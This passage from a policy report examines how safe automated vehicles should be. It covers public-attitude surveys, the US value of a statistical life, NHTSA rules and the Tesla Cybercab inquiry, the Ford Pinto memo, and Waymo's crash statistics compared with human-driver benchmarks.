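The share of participants who considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 38 percent before the workshops to 73 percent afterwards. The researchers attribute much of this support to a graph that placed the careful and competent driver well above the average driver. Some participants still found the phrase vague, and one driver preferred "exceptionally careful and competent".

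The rise therefore partly reflects how well the graph worked, and people who have not seen it may react as the participants did beforehand. The participants may also have endorsed a higher standard than the one in the draft. The researchers recommend explaining that the standard matches only "the very best drivers", but the draft's tenth principle refers to drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow the rules, which could describe many ordinary people when they are driving well.

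Participants mostly described careful driving as a set of behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and being considerate. The researchers recommended building the Statement around these behaviours. They also recommended detailed outcome measures, because participants feared that companies would let standards slip. The department's draft follows the first recommendation but contains no outcomes beyond the Act's two aims.

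Views conflicted on how strictly a self-driving car should follow the rules. Rural drivers wanted it to cross road markings when a safe manoeuvre required it, while rural non-drivers wanted it to keep very closely to the Highway Code.

When asked afterwards which single type of evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world safety results, and only 6 chose explanations of how the system works. This suggests that many would be content for an expert to receive the explanation on their behalf, though they may still think explanations are important, since they could pick only one answer.

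The researchers stress that the sample does not represent the country. Its value lies in showing how people reason once they have some information.

### Four to five times as safe

A larger survey tried to measure how much safer people want self-driving vehicles to be. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, analysed answers from 1,048 people in South Korea and China, approached in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls. Each person rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, for either human-driven or self-driving vehicles, assigned at random. They chose from four answers ranging from "never accept" to "fully accept", and did not have to say how many times safer self-driving vehicles should be.

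The researchers then worked out how acceptance fell as the risk rose. For each type of vehicle, they calculated the risk that a given share of people would accept, then divided the figure for human-driven vehicles by the figure for self-driving ones. For deaths, this ratio averaged 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China, which they summarise as a demand that self-driving vehicles be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. For injuries, it averaged 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

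If the invented fleet were four to five times as safe as human drivers, it would cause between 0.24 and 0.3 deaths a year. Careful and competent drivers would cause 0.55 over the same mileage, which makes them only about 2.2 times as safe as the average driver. On these invented figures, the British standard would fall well short of what the participants wanted.

The multiple compares two sets of answers, and both sets were far stricter than real roads.

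| Annual risk of death | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Half would accept from human-driven vehicles | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 476,000 |
| Half would accept from self-driving vehicles | 1 in 455,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Actual risk on the roads | 1 in 11,800 | 1 in 5,300 |

People thus tolerate a risk from ordinary traffic that they do not call acceptable, because they want the benefits of driving. Self-driving vehicles would have to be 38 times as safe as current traffic in South Korea, and 376 times as safe as current traffic in China, for half of the participants to call their risk acceptable. A regulator who set a target of four to five times as safe as current traffic would be assuming that people will tolerate self-driving vehicles as they tolerate cars today.

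Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people wanted the risk from motor vehicles to be five to eight times lower. In Britain, the Department for Transport says a DG Cities survey found that making self-driving vehicles safer than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support. But safety was not a priority for many of those respondents, which is hard to reconcile with a demand for a fivefold improvement.

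Stated preferences like these are a poor guide to what people will do. Taken literally, the answers would rule out ordinary cars, which most participants presumably kept using. The questions also gave the risk of death without a price, a journey time or any other benefit to weigh against it, so someone who rejects a 1 in 100,000 risk on a questionnaire may accept it to get home late on a rainy night.

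In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a ride in a taxi that either had a human driver or drove itself, both exactly as safe as the average driver. The students found the risk of the self-driving car less acceptable, which the researchers attribute to lower trust in the car rather than to fear or dread. If that holds more widely, independent certification, which the British participants trusted most, might reduce the margin of safety that people ask for, even without any change in the vehicles.

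## The United States: putting a dollar value on risk reduction

Liu and colleagues asked people to judge risks that had no price attached. American economists prefer to study choices in which people trade money against safety, and use them to estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL). Federal agencies use the VSL to decide whether a proposed safety rule is worth its cost, but nobody has to make this calculation before a self-driving vehicle goes on an American road.

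### Estimating the value from wages and purchases

The formula is

VSL = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in risk

With the earlier figures of $140 and 1 in 100,000, that is $140 ÷ 0.00001 = $14 million. This is a rate for small risks, not the price at which a person would agree to die. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has proposed the less alarming name "value of mortality risk".

Many estimates come from wages. Suppose two warehouse jobs are alike, except that one kills 4 in 100,000 workers a year and the other kills 9 in 100,000 and pays $700 a year more. Dividing $700 by the extra risk of 5 in 100,000 gives $14 million. Real jobs are never this similar, so economists compare thousands of workers and estimate how pay changes with the death rate after accounting for education, experience and industry.

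Purchases provide similar evidence. A driver who pays $420 for a safety option that lasts ten years and cuts the annual risk of dying by 3 in a million is paying $42 a year for it. That implies a VSL of at least $14 million, since the driver might have been willing to pay more.

Both methods assume that people know the risks. If the warehouse workers believe the extra danger is half what it really is, they are demanding $700 for a risk of 2.5 in 100,000, and their true VSL is $28 million. People who take dangerous jobs may also mind danger less than most, or have fewer alternatives.

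The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives a figure of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department adjusts this figure for changes in prices and real incomes.

It values an injury as a fraction of a VSL, according to how much length and quality of life the injury typically costs.

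| Injury | Fraction of a VSL | Value at $14.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $43,000 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.5 million |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.8 million |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.4 million |

One version of the invented fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers but a larger number of serious injuries. The fleet does less total harm than human drivers if those injuries rate as "serious" on the department's scale, but more if they all rate one level higher.

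### The emergency braking rule

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the Department of Transportation agency that regulates vehicle safety, used the VSL in a 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking. The rule requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically when they are about to hit a vehicle or pedestrian ahead, including pedestrians in the dark. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets out the rule's costs and benefits.

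| | NHTSA's estimate (2020 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Annual cost | $354 million |
| Deaths prevented | 362 |
| Injuries prevented or made less severe | 24,321 |
| Value of the benefits | $6.18 billion to $7.61 billion |
| Net benefit | $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion |

Most of the cost is for better software in every new vehicle. NHTSA first assumed that software would be enough, but after manufacturers and others commented, it added the cost of a second radar sensor for 5 percent of vehicles. The benefits are given as a range because a car sold today prevents crashes over many years, and the agency discounted later benefits at two different rates, 3 and 7 percent a year.

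At the then-current VSL of $11.6 million, the 362 lives alone are worth $4.2 billion before discounting, about twelve times the cost. NHTSA also counts injuries as fractions of a death, which brings the rule's cost to between $550,000 and $680,000 for each "equivalent life" saved. Its benefits would therefore have exceeded its cost even with a VSL of $700,000. Congress had ordered NHTSA in 2021 to write such a rule, so the agency could decide how demanding to make it but not whether to issue one.

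The rule's future is still unsettled despite its large net benefit. The main carmakers' association challenged it in court in January 2025, after the association's president had said the rule would make vehicles more expensive without really improving safety. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the case is on hold while the department prepares a proposal to extend the 2029 deadline by two years. By NHTSA's figures, building vehicles without the required brakes for two more years could lead to about 720 more deaths over those vehicles' lifetimes. The true number would be lower because the agency expects many vehicles to meet the standard early.

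### The sensor upgrade

Under plain cost-benefit analysis, a regulator would not require the invented fleet's sensor upgrade, because it costs $2 million a year and the deaths it prevents are valued at $1.4 million a year. The Australian draft could require it under its test of gross disproportion. The upgrade would pass a cost-benefit test if it also prevented one serious injury every two years, a benefit worth about $735,000 a year.

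Cost-benefit analysis also sets no upper limit on risk. A fleet that killed 2 people a year where human drivers would kill 1.2 would add $11.2 million a year in costs, but it would still pass if cheaper and more convenient travel were worth more than that. The analysis does not penalise the version of the hypothetical driving software that might kill 100 people at once, because the expected deaths from both versions are valued at $1.4 million a year.

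### Manufacturers certify their own vehicles

NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them. NHTSA does not approve vehicles before they go on sale, but it investigates if a certified vehicle appears not to comply.

These standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that they are primarily for human-driven vehicles. None of them tests whether an automated driving system (ADS) can drive, so a company can add an ADS to an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals and still meet every federal standard, however badly the software drives. Some states, including California, also require a permit.

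Federal officials do examine a vehicle in advance if it cannot meet a standard and its manufacturer asks for an exemption. One of the grounds for an exemption requires the vehicle to be at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply. The exemption must also be in the public interest. Under NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency can set tight operating conditions at first and relax them as the software improves.

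Zoox, whose robotaxi has no manual controls, applied in September 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards. NHTSA approved the request in July 2026, according to *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026).

### The Cybercab inquiry

Tesla certified that its Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, meets every applicable standard, and it did not ask for an exemption. On 3 September 2026, it began offering rides in a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which opened the inquiry, estimates that it covers 1,000 vehicles. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), Tesla maintains that the car complies and does not need an exemption, which would limit production.

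The inquiry concerns the data and reasoning behind Tesla's certification, including whether the company decided that some standards do not apply to a car without a driver. On 10 September, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information, to be answered under oath. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) describes several of them. NHTSA asked how the car meets a standard requiring a foot control to activate the brakes. It also asked about mirrors, turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back, and whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Tesla responded by the extended deadline of 30 October but marked its entire response confidential.

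None of the questions Rivers describes concerns how well the car drives. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to stop requiring hand or foot brake controls in vehicles that no human can drive, while keeping the limits on stopping distance. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington, notes that the agency treats whether a vehicle brakes at the right moment as separate from the brake standard. If the proposal becomes law, the Cybercab could go from failing the brake standard to passing it with no change in its driving.

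The inquiry still has a purpose, because self-certification would mean very little if companies could decide for themselves which standards apply to them. But even a complete victory for Tesla would not show that the Cybercab drives safely.

### When is a defect an unreasonable risk?

NHTSA's main power over bad driving is the recall. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires manufacturers to fix safety defects, and defines safety as protection from "unreasonable risk" of accidents, death and injury. A vehicle can meet every standard and still have such a defect. If a manufacturer refuses to recall it, the government has to prove its case in court.

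The leading tests for whether a vehicle is defective come from lawsuits against General Motors in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In a 1975 case, wheels had broken on pickup trucks, often because owners had overloaded the trucks with camper bodies. The court held that a vehicle is defective if a part fails a significant number of times in normal operation, which includes misuse the manufacturer could have foreseen but not ordinary wear. A significant number need not be large, and depends on facts such as how often comparable parts fail and how important the part is to safety.

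In a 1977 case about carburettors that leaked fuel and caused engine fires, General Motors argued that very few people were likely to be hurt. The court replied that when a defect is this dangerous, and some fires are certain to happen, even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries is unreasonable.

This is much stricter than cost-benefit analysis. Suppose the invented fleet has a software fault at railway crossings that causes 0.02 deaths a year, and fixing it would cost $1 million a year. Preventing those deaths is worth $280,000 a year, so the fix fails a cost-benefit test. Under the reasoning in the carburettor case, NHTSA could still demand a recall, and the fleet's low overall death rate would not be a defence. The Act has an exception for defects that are inconsequential to safety, but none for defects that are expensive to fix.

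The tests are harder to apply to driving decisions than to parts. A broken wheel is easy to identify, but people may disagree about whether a robotaxi that merged late and got hit has "failed". The government had a similar problem in 1988, when it lost a case over General Motors cars whose rear wheels allegedly locked too early under braking. All cars skid sometimes, so reports of skidding were not enough to prove a defect.

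NHTSA has nevertheless begun to treat poor driving as a possible defect. In May 2026 it opened an investigation into the robotaxi developer Avride after crashes in Texas. Covington quotes the agency as questioning the system's "competence" at changing lanes and responding to vehicles ahead and to stationary objects that partly block the lane. Other companies have issued recalls over specific behaviours, such as failing to stop for school buses.

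The agency learns about many of these problems from crash reports, which it has required since 2021. It received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS between June and the end of 2025. NHTSA says that by July 2026, following up on reports about automated driving and driver assistance had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls. The agency can find problems this way that nobody predicted, but usually only after vehicles have crashed.

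### Toward a federal driving test

NHTSA has been considering a more direct approach for years. In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), it asked for ideas on how to define and assess the safety of automated driving systems objectively. In the last days of the Biden administration, the agency proposed a voluntary programme called AV STEP. It withdrew the proposal in June 2026, noting that few companies seemed likely to join and that safety groups thought a voluntary programme was inadequate.

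In March 2026 the agency started work on mandatory performance requirements. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026) that the agency would first identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. Officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

By law, such a standard must be practicable and objective. Morrison wants manufacturers to be able to "know with certainty" whether their vehicles pass. A requirement that a vehicle traveling at 30 mph stop for a mannequin would qualify. Britain's "careful and competent" driver benchmark would be much harder to turn into a federal standard.

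A safety case presents the same difficulty, because somebody has to judge whether the argument is convincing. No federal standard requires one. The United States voted in June 2026 for the UN's technical regulation, which requires one, but NHTSA would still have to adopt it through its own rulemaking. The agency could perhaps require manufacturers to certify that they have a safety case covering a list of topics. That requirement would be objective, but a bad safety case might meet it as easily as a good one.

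Congress could change the system. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would direct NHTSA to write safety regulations specifically for automated vehicles and would let companies remove manual controls. The BUILD America 250 Act, which a House committee approved in May, would create federal safety requirements for automated trucks and buses. It would also require a person on board automated school buses and automated vehicles carrying hazardous materials. A third bill would give NHTSA one year to decide on each exemption request.

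NHTSA would probably use the VSL again for any new driving standard, because it would have to estimate the standard's costs and benefits. The costs would include any extra deaths caused by delaying vehicles that are safer than human drivers. If a new test kept the invented fleet off the road for a year, human drivers would cause 0.6 more deaths than the fleet would have, a loss of $8.4 million. To justify that loss, the test would need to prevent more than $8.4 million in harm by keeping less safe fleets off the road or making them safer.

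A favourable analysis might not be enough for a new rule to be issued. Covington points out that a January 2025 executive order requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulatory one. NHTSA has some to count towards that requirement, because it published 14 rules in June 2026 that removed obsolete text.

### Imposed risks and unequal incomes

One objection to the value of a statistical life (VSL) is that it is estimated largely from the choices of people who accepted a risk in exchange for pay. A pedestrian put at risk by a robotaxi gets no such payment. Someone who would accept a dangerous job for an extra $700 a year might reasonably object to a company imposing the same danger without paying them.

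Economists reply that regulators face the trade-off even if they refuse to use a number. A regulator who rejects a $2 million upgrade that would save 0.1 lives has in effect decided that saving a life is not worth $20 million. This is a good argument for making the figure explicit. But the right figure for a pedestrian may not be the one inferred from the extra pay workers accept for riskier jobs, and a regulator could use the same method with a higher value for imposed risks.

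The VSL also depends on ability to pay. Suppose the richer half of a city's residents would each pay $210 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, and the poorer half would each pay $70. Their VSLs are $21 million and $7 million. An agency that used separate values could justify spending three times as much on a crossing in a rich neighbourhood as on one in a poor neighbourhood.

The Department of Transportation avoids this by using one value for everyone, but that can leave poorer residents worse off if everyone also pays. At the average VSL of $14 million, a measure that provides this reduction for $100 per resident easily passes a cost-benefit test, but poorer residents would be paying $100 for something they value at $70. Some economists would accept this because using a single value treats lives equally. Others would rather give poorer people money through taxes and benefits and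 let them decide how to spend it.

Another option is to give more weight to benefits that go to poorer people. The Biden administration included such weights in its revision of the government's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, which the Trump administration revoked. In *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Viscusi (2025) argues that the revision mostly made it easier for regulations to pass. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its own 2024 guidance on the VSL partly over a similar concern, the appearance of "improperly inflating benefits". It also cited weaknesses in the evidence.

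Even when everyone's life is valued equally, the people who benefit may not be the people who bear the risk. One version of the invented fleet prevents 0.7 occupant deaths a year and causes 0.1 extra pedestrian deaths. The occupants gain $9.8 million and the pedestrians lose $1.4 million, so the fleet passes the cost-benefit test with a net benefit of $8.4 million. Economists often defend such results on the grounds that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. But the test does not require the winners to pay anything, so pedestrians may bear the added risk without compensation.

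### The Ford Pinto

The best-known example used against pricing lives is the Ford Pinto, a small car from the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. A crash in 1972 killed the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burned her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. In 1978 a California jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut this to $3.5 million, which an appeals court upheld in 1981. According to evidence at the trial, changes costing about $15 per car would have made the tank much safer.

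Many accounts blame a 1973 Ford memo that compared the cost of preventing fires with the value of the lives saved.

| | Number | Value or cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| Vehicles to modify | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

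The benefits came to $49.5 million, far below the cost. The law professor Gary Schwartz explained in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford had prepared the memo for NHTSA as a comment on a proposed standard. The memo concerned fuel leaks in rollovers and covered cars and light trucks across the industry. It played no part in the design of the Pinto's tank, and the Grimshaw jury never saw it.

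The $200,000 figure also came from NHTSA, which had based it mainly on lost earnings. Economists now consider this a serious mistake, because people value their lives for more than their wages. With a value above about $690,000 per death, the memo's calculation would have favoured the modification. The method is therefore defensible, but this doesn't excuse Ford, which had cheap ways to protect the Pinto's tank and chose not to use them.

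The Pinto also shows the limits of self-certification. When most Pintos were sold, federal standards did not include a rear-impact test for fuel tanks, so the car could meet every standard. Ford recalled 1.5 million vehicles in 1978, after NHTSA made an initial finding that the tank was defective.

A higher VSL might not protect a company in court. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), Viscusi asked people eligible for jury service to set damages in hypothetical car-safety cases. They tended to punish companies that had done a cost-benefit analysis, and using a higher VSL did not make them more lenient. A robotaxi company might therefore prefer not to write down how it weighs safety against cost, which would make its decisions harder for a regulator to check.

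## Waymo: what crash statistics can show

Every test so far depends on an estimate of how much harm an automated driving system (ADS) causes. The best evidence comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those that human drivers would have over the same distance in the same places. The comparison counts every crash involving contact between a Waymo vehicle and another road user or object, regardless of fault, unless the Waymo was properly parked.

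| Crashes involving | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| A pedestrian, with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| A cyclist, with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| A motorcyclist, with injury | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

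The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's percentages. The intervals account for chance in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human rate, so they are a little too narrow.

One version of the hypothetical fleet saved vehicle occupants but made the streets more dangerous for pedestrians. Waymo's injury figures show no such pattern, since crashes fell for all three groups outside cars. The figures don't separate out smaller groups, such as children or wheelchair users.

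Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the rate for human drivers varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. As a result, Waymo's rate is 90 percent lower than the human rate in San Francisco but only 65 percent lower in Los Angeles. The size of the difference depends a good deal on how Waymo calculates the human rate.

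### Police reports and insurance claims

Six Waymo researchers published an earlier version of the comparison in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, and uses police records for the human benchmark. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes than the human benchmark at all three levels of severity. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96 percent fewer injury crashes (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent) and 91 percent fewer airbag crashes (76 to 98 percent).

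The researchers also sorted the crashes into eleven types and found none that was significantly more common with Waymo. Some types are rare, so the researchers could have missed a modest increase in one of them.

The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo compared other people's insurance claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles with claims against human drivers, adjusted for zip code. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury. Waymo had nine property claims where human drivers would have had about 78, and two injury claims where they would have had about 26. Those counts imply intervals of roughly 78 to 95 percent for the reduction in property claims and 72 to 99 percent for the reduction in injury claims.

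Swiss Re's second benchmark included only cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety equipment. Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims. This partly answers Koopman and Widen's concern about a risk subsidy, in which good equipment hides bad driving.

People usually claim against a driver they hold responsible, so the insurance study roughly counts the crashes that were Waymo's fault. Koopman and Widen wanted companies to do better than human drivers both on those crashes and on all crashes, and on this evidence Waymo does. But Waymo helped produce both studies. At least three of the six people who wrote Swiss Re's earlier study, which covered 3.8 million miles, worked for Waymo.

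### Building the human benchmark

Police databases record each crash once, while a robotaxi company divides its own vehicles' crashes by its own miles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. To make the human rate comparable with its own, Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes in the police data. Each crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

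Waymo limits the crash data for human drivers to passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways because it hasn't yet driven enough on them to make a comparison.

Crash rates also vary within a county. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do half their driving in each. Their average is 4, but a robotaxi fleet that does 90 percent of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6. Waymo makes this adjustment using a map of where its vehicles drive.

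Human drivers also fail to report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, according to a federal estimate, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. The estimate is national and may not fit every city. Without the correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

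The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are yearly averages. Crash rates are higher late at night. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving then than people do, the benchmark understates how often human drivers would crash if they drove the same hours.

The benchmark describes the average driver. Waymo also has a stricter benchmark, a model of a driver who is unimpaired and has "eyes on the conflict". It uses this model only in simulation, because nobody knows how many miles such people drive or how often they crash. For one simulation, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

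The lack of a crash rate for careful drivers matters less because Waymo's rate is so far below the human average. Its rate of injury crashes is 18 percent of the average human rate, so careful drivers would do better only if their rate were even lower. In the example used for the British standard, careful drivers caused 46 percent as many deaths as drivers in general.

### What companies must report

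All these crash counts rely on reports that NHTSA requires under its Standing General Order. Companies must report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Each report lists the worst injury, whether airbags deployed, the speed and the type of operator, and includes a short narrative.

NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) required companies to report even a scratch. A third version, which the Department of Transportation dates to 16 June 2025, added minimum levels of damage similar to those for police reports. This removes many trivial incidents, so a fall in a company's total after June 2025 may reflect only the new threshold. Companies must still report crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, so Waymo's main comparisons can continue across the change.

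NHTSA removed the zip code from the form in June 2025 and restored it that September. It now classifies each crash by the system that was switched on, not by the equipment the car carried. It is still asking companies to correct reports in which they confused an ADS with driver assistance.

The order does not require companies to report mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. It records only the worst injury in each crash, so a crash that hurts one person can look the same as one that hurts five. Companies can also redact their crash narratives.

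To count serious-injury crashes, Waymo relies on police reports as well as federal ones. When a federal report alleges a serious injury or a death, the company requests the police report and counts the crash if the police recorded an incapacitating or fatal injury. If the police report has not arrived in time, Waymo marks the crash "unknown". Only three crashes are confirmed, so if late reports added three more, the reduction would fall from 95 to 90 percent. Waymo's method could also miss a crash that a company called "moderate" and the police called serious.

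### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The paper started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. It excluded many duplicates, as well as records of events such as a parking gate arm hitting a car, which left 736 crashes.

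The researchers read the narrative of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved a Waymo vehicle with no human driver. Those vehicles drove about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. For crashes with injuries, it was 81 percent lower (68 to 89 percent).

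These judgements are subjective, but changing them does not reverse the result if trivial crashes are still left out. Waymo's rate would be 88 percent lower than the human rate if only the 25 definite cases were counted. Raw totals from the federal database are misleading because they include even trivial crashes. Counting all 372 of Waymo's driverless crashes would make its rate 83 percent higher than the human rate.

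Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's vehicles ran into the car ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40 percent less often, though that difference could be due to chance. Waymo's fleet does not resemble Koopman and Widen's hypothetical one, which brakes so unexpectedly that other cars hit it twice as often.

The two benchmarks differ most in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. They did not correct for unreported crashes, and they used the whole urban area without giving more weight to the streets where Waymo drives. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the conditions its cars face, but Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 47 percent lower than even the 1.27 benchmark. It is therefore fairly clear that Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is lower than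 the human rate, but very uncertain how much lower.

Waymo told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the study confirmed the company's own analyses. The study has independent authors and an independent method of counting, but it uses Waymo's mileage figures and crash descriptions.

### Companies that don't publish their mileage

Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. Zoox had reported 53 of the 736 crashes, but there is no way to tell whether that is a lot without knowing how many miles its vehicles drove.

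California's permit rules have produced some figures for other companies. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) uses them to compare robotaxis in San Francisco with human Uber drivers. In about 1 million driverless miles, Waymo's vehicles crashed less often than the Uber drivers. Vehicles from Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, crashed significantly more often than the Uber drivers in about 750,000 miles. Waymo's results therefore don't show how safe another company's vehicles are.

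Without mileage data, researchers can still learn a little from the mix of crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) examines this mix for every company that files federal reports. If 30 percent of a company's crashes are rear-end collisions, compared with 20 percent for human drivers, its vehicles may have a braking problem, or they may avoid other crashes so well that rear-end collisions make up a larger share of the remainder. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, even though it has 48 percent fewer of these collisions than human drivers would.

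### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

The earlier formula for the chance of driving a number of hours without a death works for miles too. For a clean record to count as evidence with 95 percent confidence, this chance has to be 5 percent or less at the rate one wants to rule out:

e^(−rate × miles) = 0.05, so miles = ln(20) ÷ rate ≈ 3 ÷ rate

At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the formula gives 3 ÷ 0.000000012 = 250 million miles. Injury crashes are much more common, at 3.77 per million miles, so for them it gives less than a million miles.

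Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND made this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they arrived at 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed about 12.5 years to drive that far. They concluded that companies could not prove their vehicles safe by test driving before putting them on sale.

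Waymo's total mileage passed 250 million between March and June 2026, but it accumulated those miles by carrying paying passengers. Kalra and Paddock were right that a company could not drive enough miles to prove its vehicles safe before deploying them.

The formula also requires a record with no deaths, and each death raises the distance needed. Waymo's vehicles have been in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and another driver then struck him and fled.

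| Deaths observed | Miles needed to rule out 1.2 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 395 million |
| 2 | 525 million |

Other drivers seem to have caused these two crashes. If the crashes are left out for that reason, the human benchmark must also leave out drivers who were not to blame for the fatal crashes they were in. That would lower the benchmark and increase the distance needed again.

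A local benchmark gives a slightly better idea of how Waymo compares with human drivers on fatal crashes. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the usual death rate because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's three serious-injury crashes include any fatal ones, so unless a police report is missing, it has had two or three fatal crashes. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time, and three or fewer about 15 percent of the time.

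This points towards fewer deaths but falls short of the usual standard of proof. It may also overstate the reduction, because Waymo seems to do more of its driving on slow streets, where crashes kill fewer people. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately, and it combines them with serious injuries.

The fall in serious injuries is the best reason to expect fewer deaths. Waymo's software also avoids drunk driving, speeding and phone use, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. The inference fails only if the vehicles have an unusual fault that kills people but rarely causes nonfatal injuries. Version B of the hypothetical driving software has a rare fault of this kind, and a company could run it for a decade with crash statistics as good as Waymo's.

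### Objections and replies

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so there are fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty vehicle, and 81 percent of those caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent when someone was on board. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that the reduction in airbag crashes, 82 percent, is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes. Empty seats may explain part of the reduction in injuries, but they can't explain the reduction in airbag crashes.

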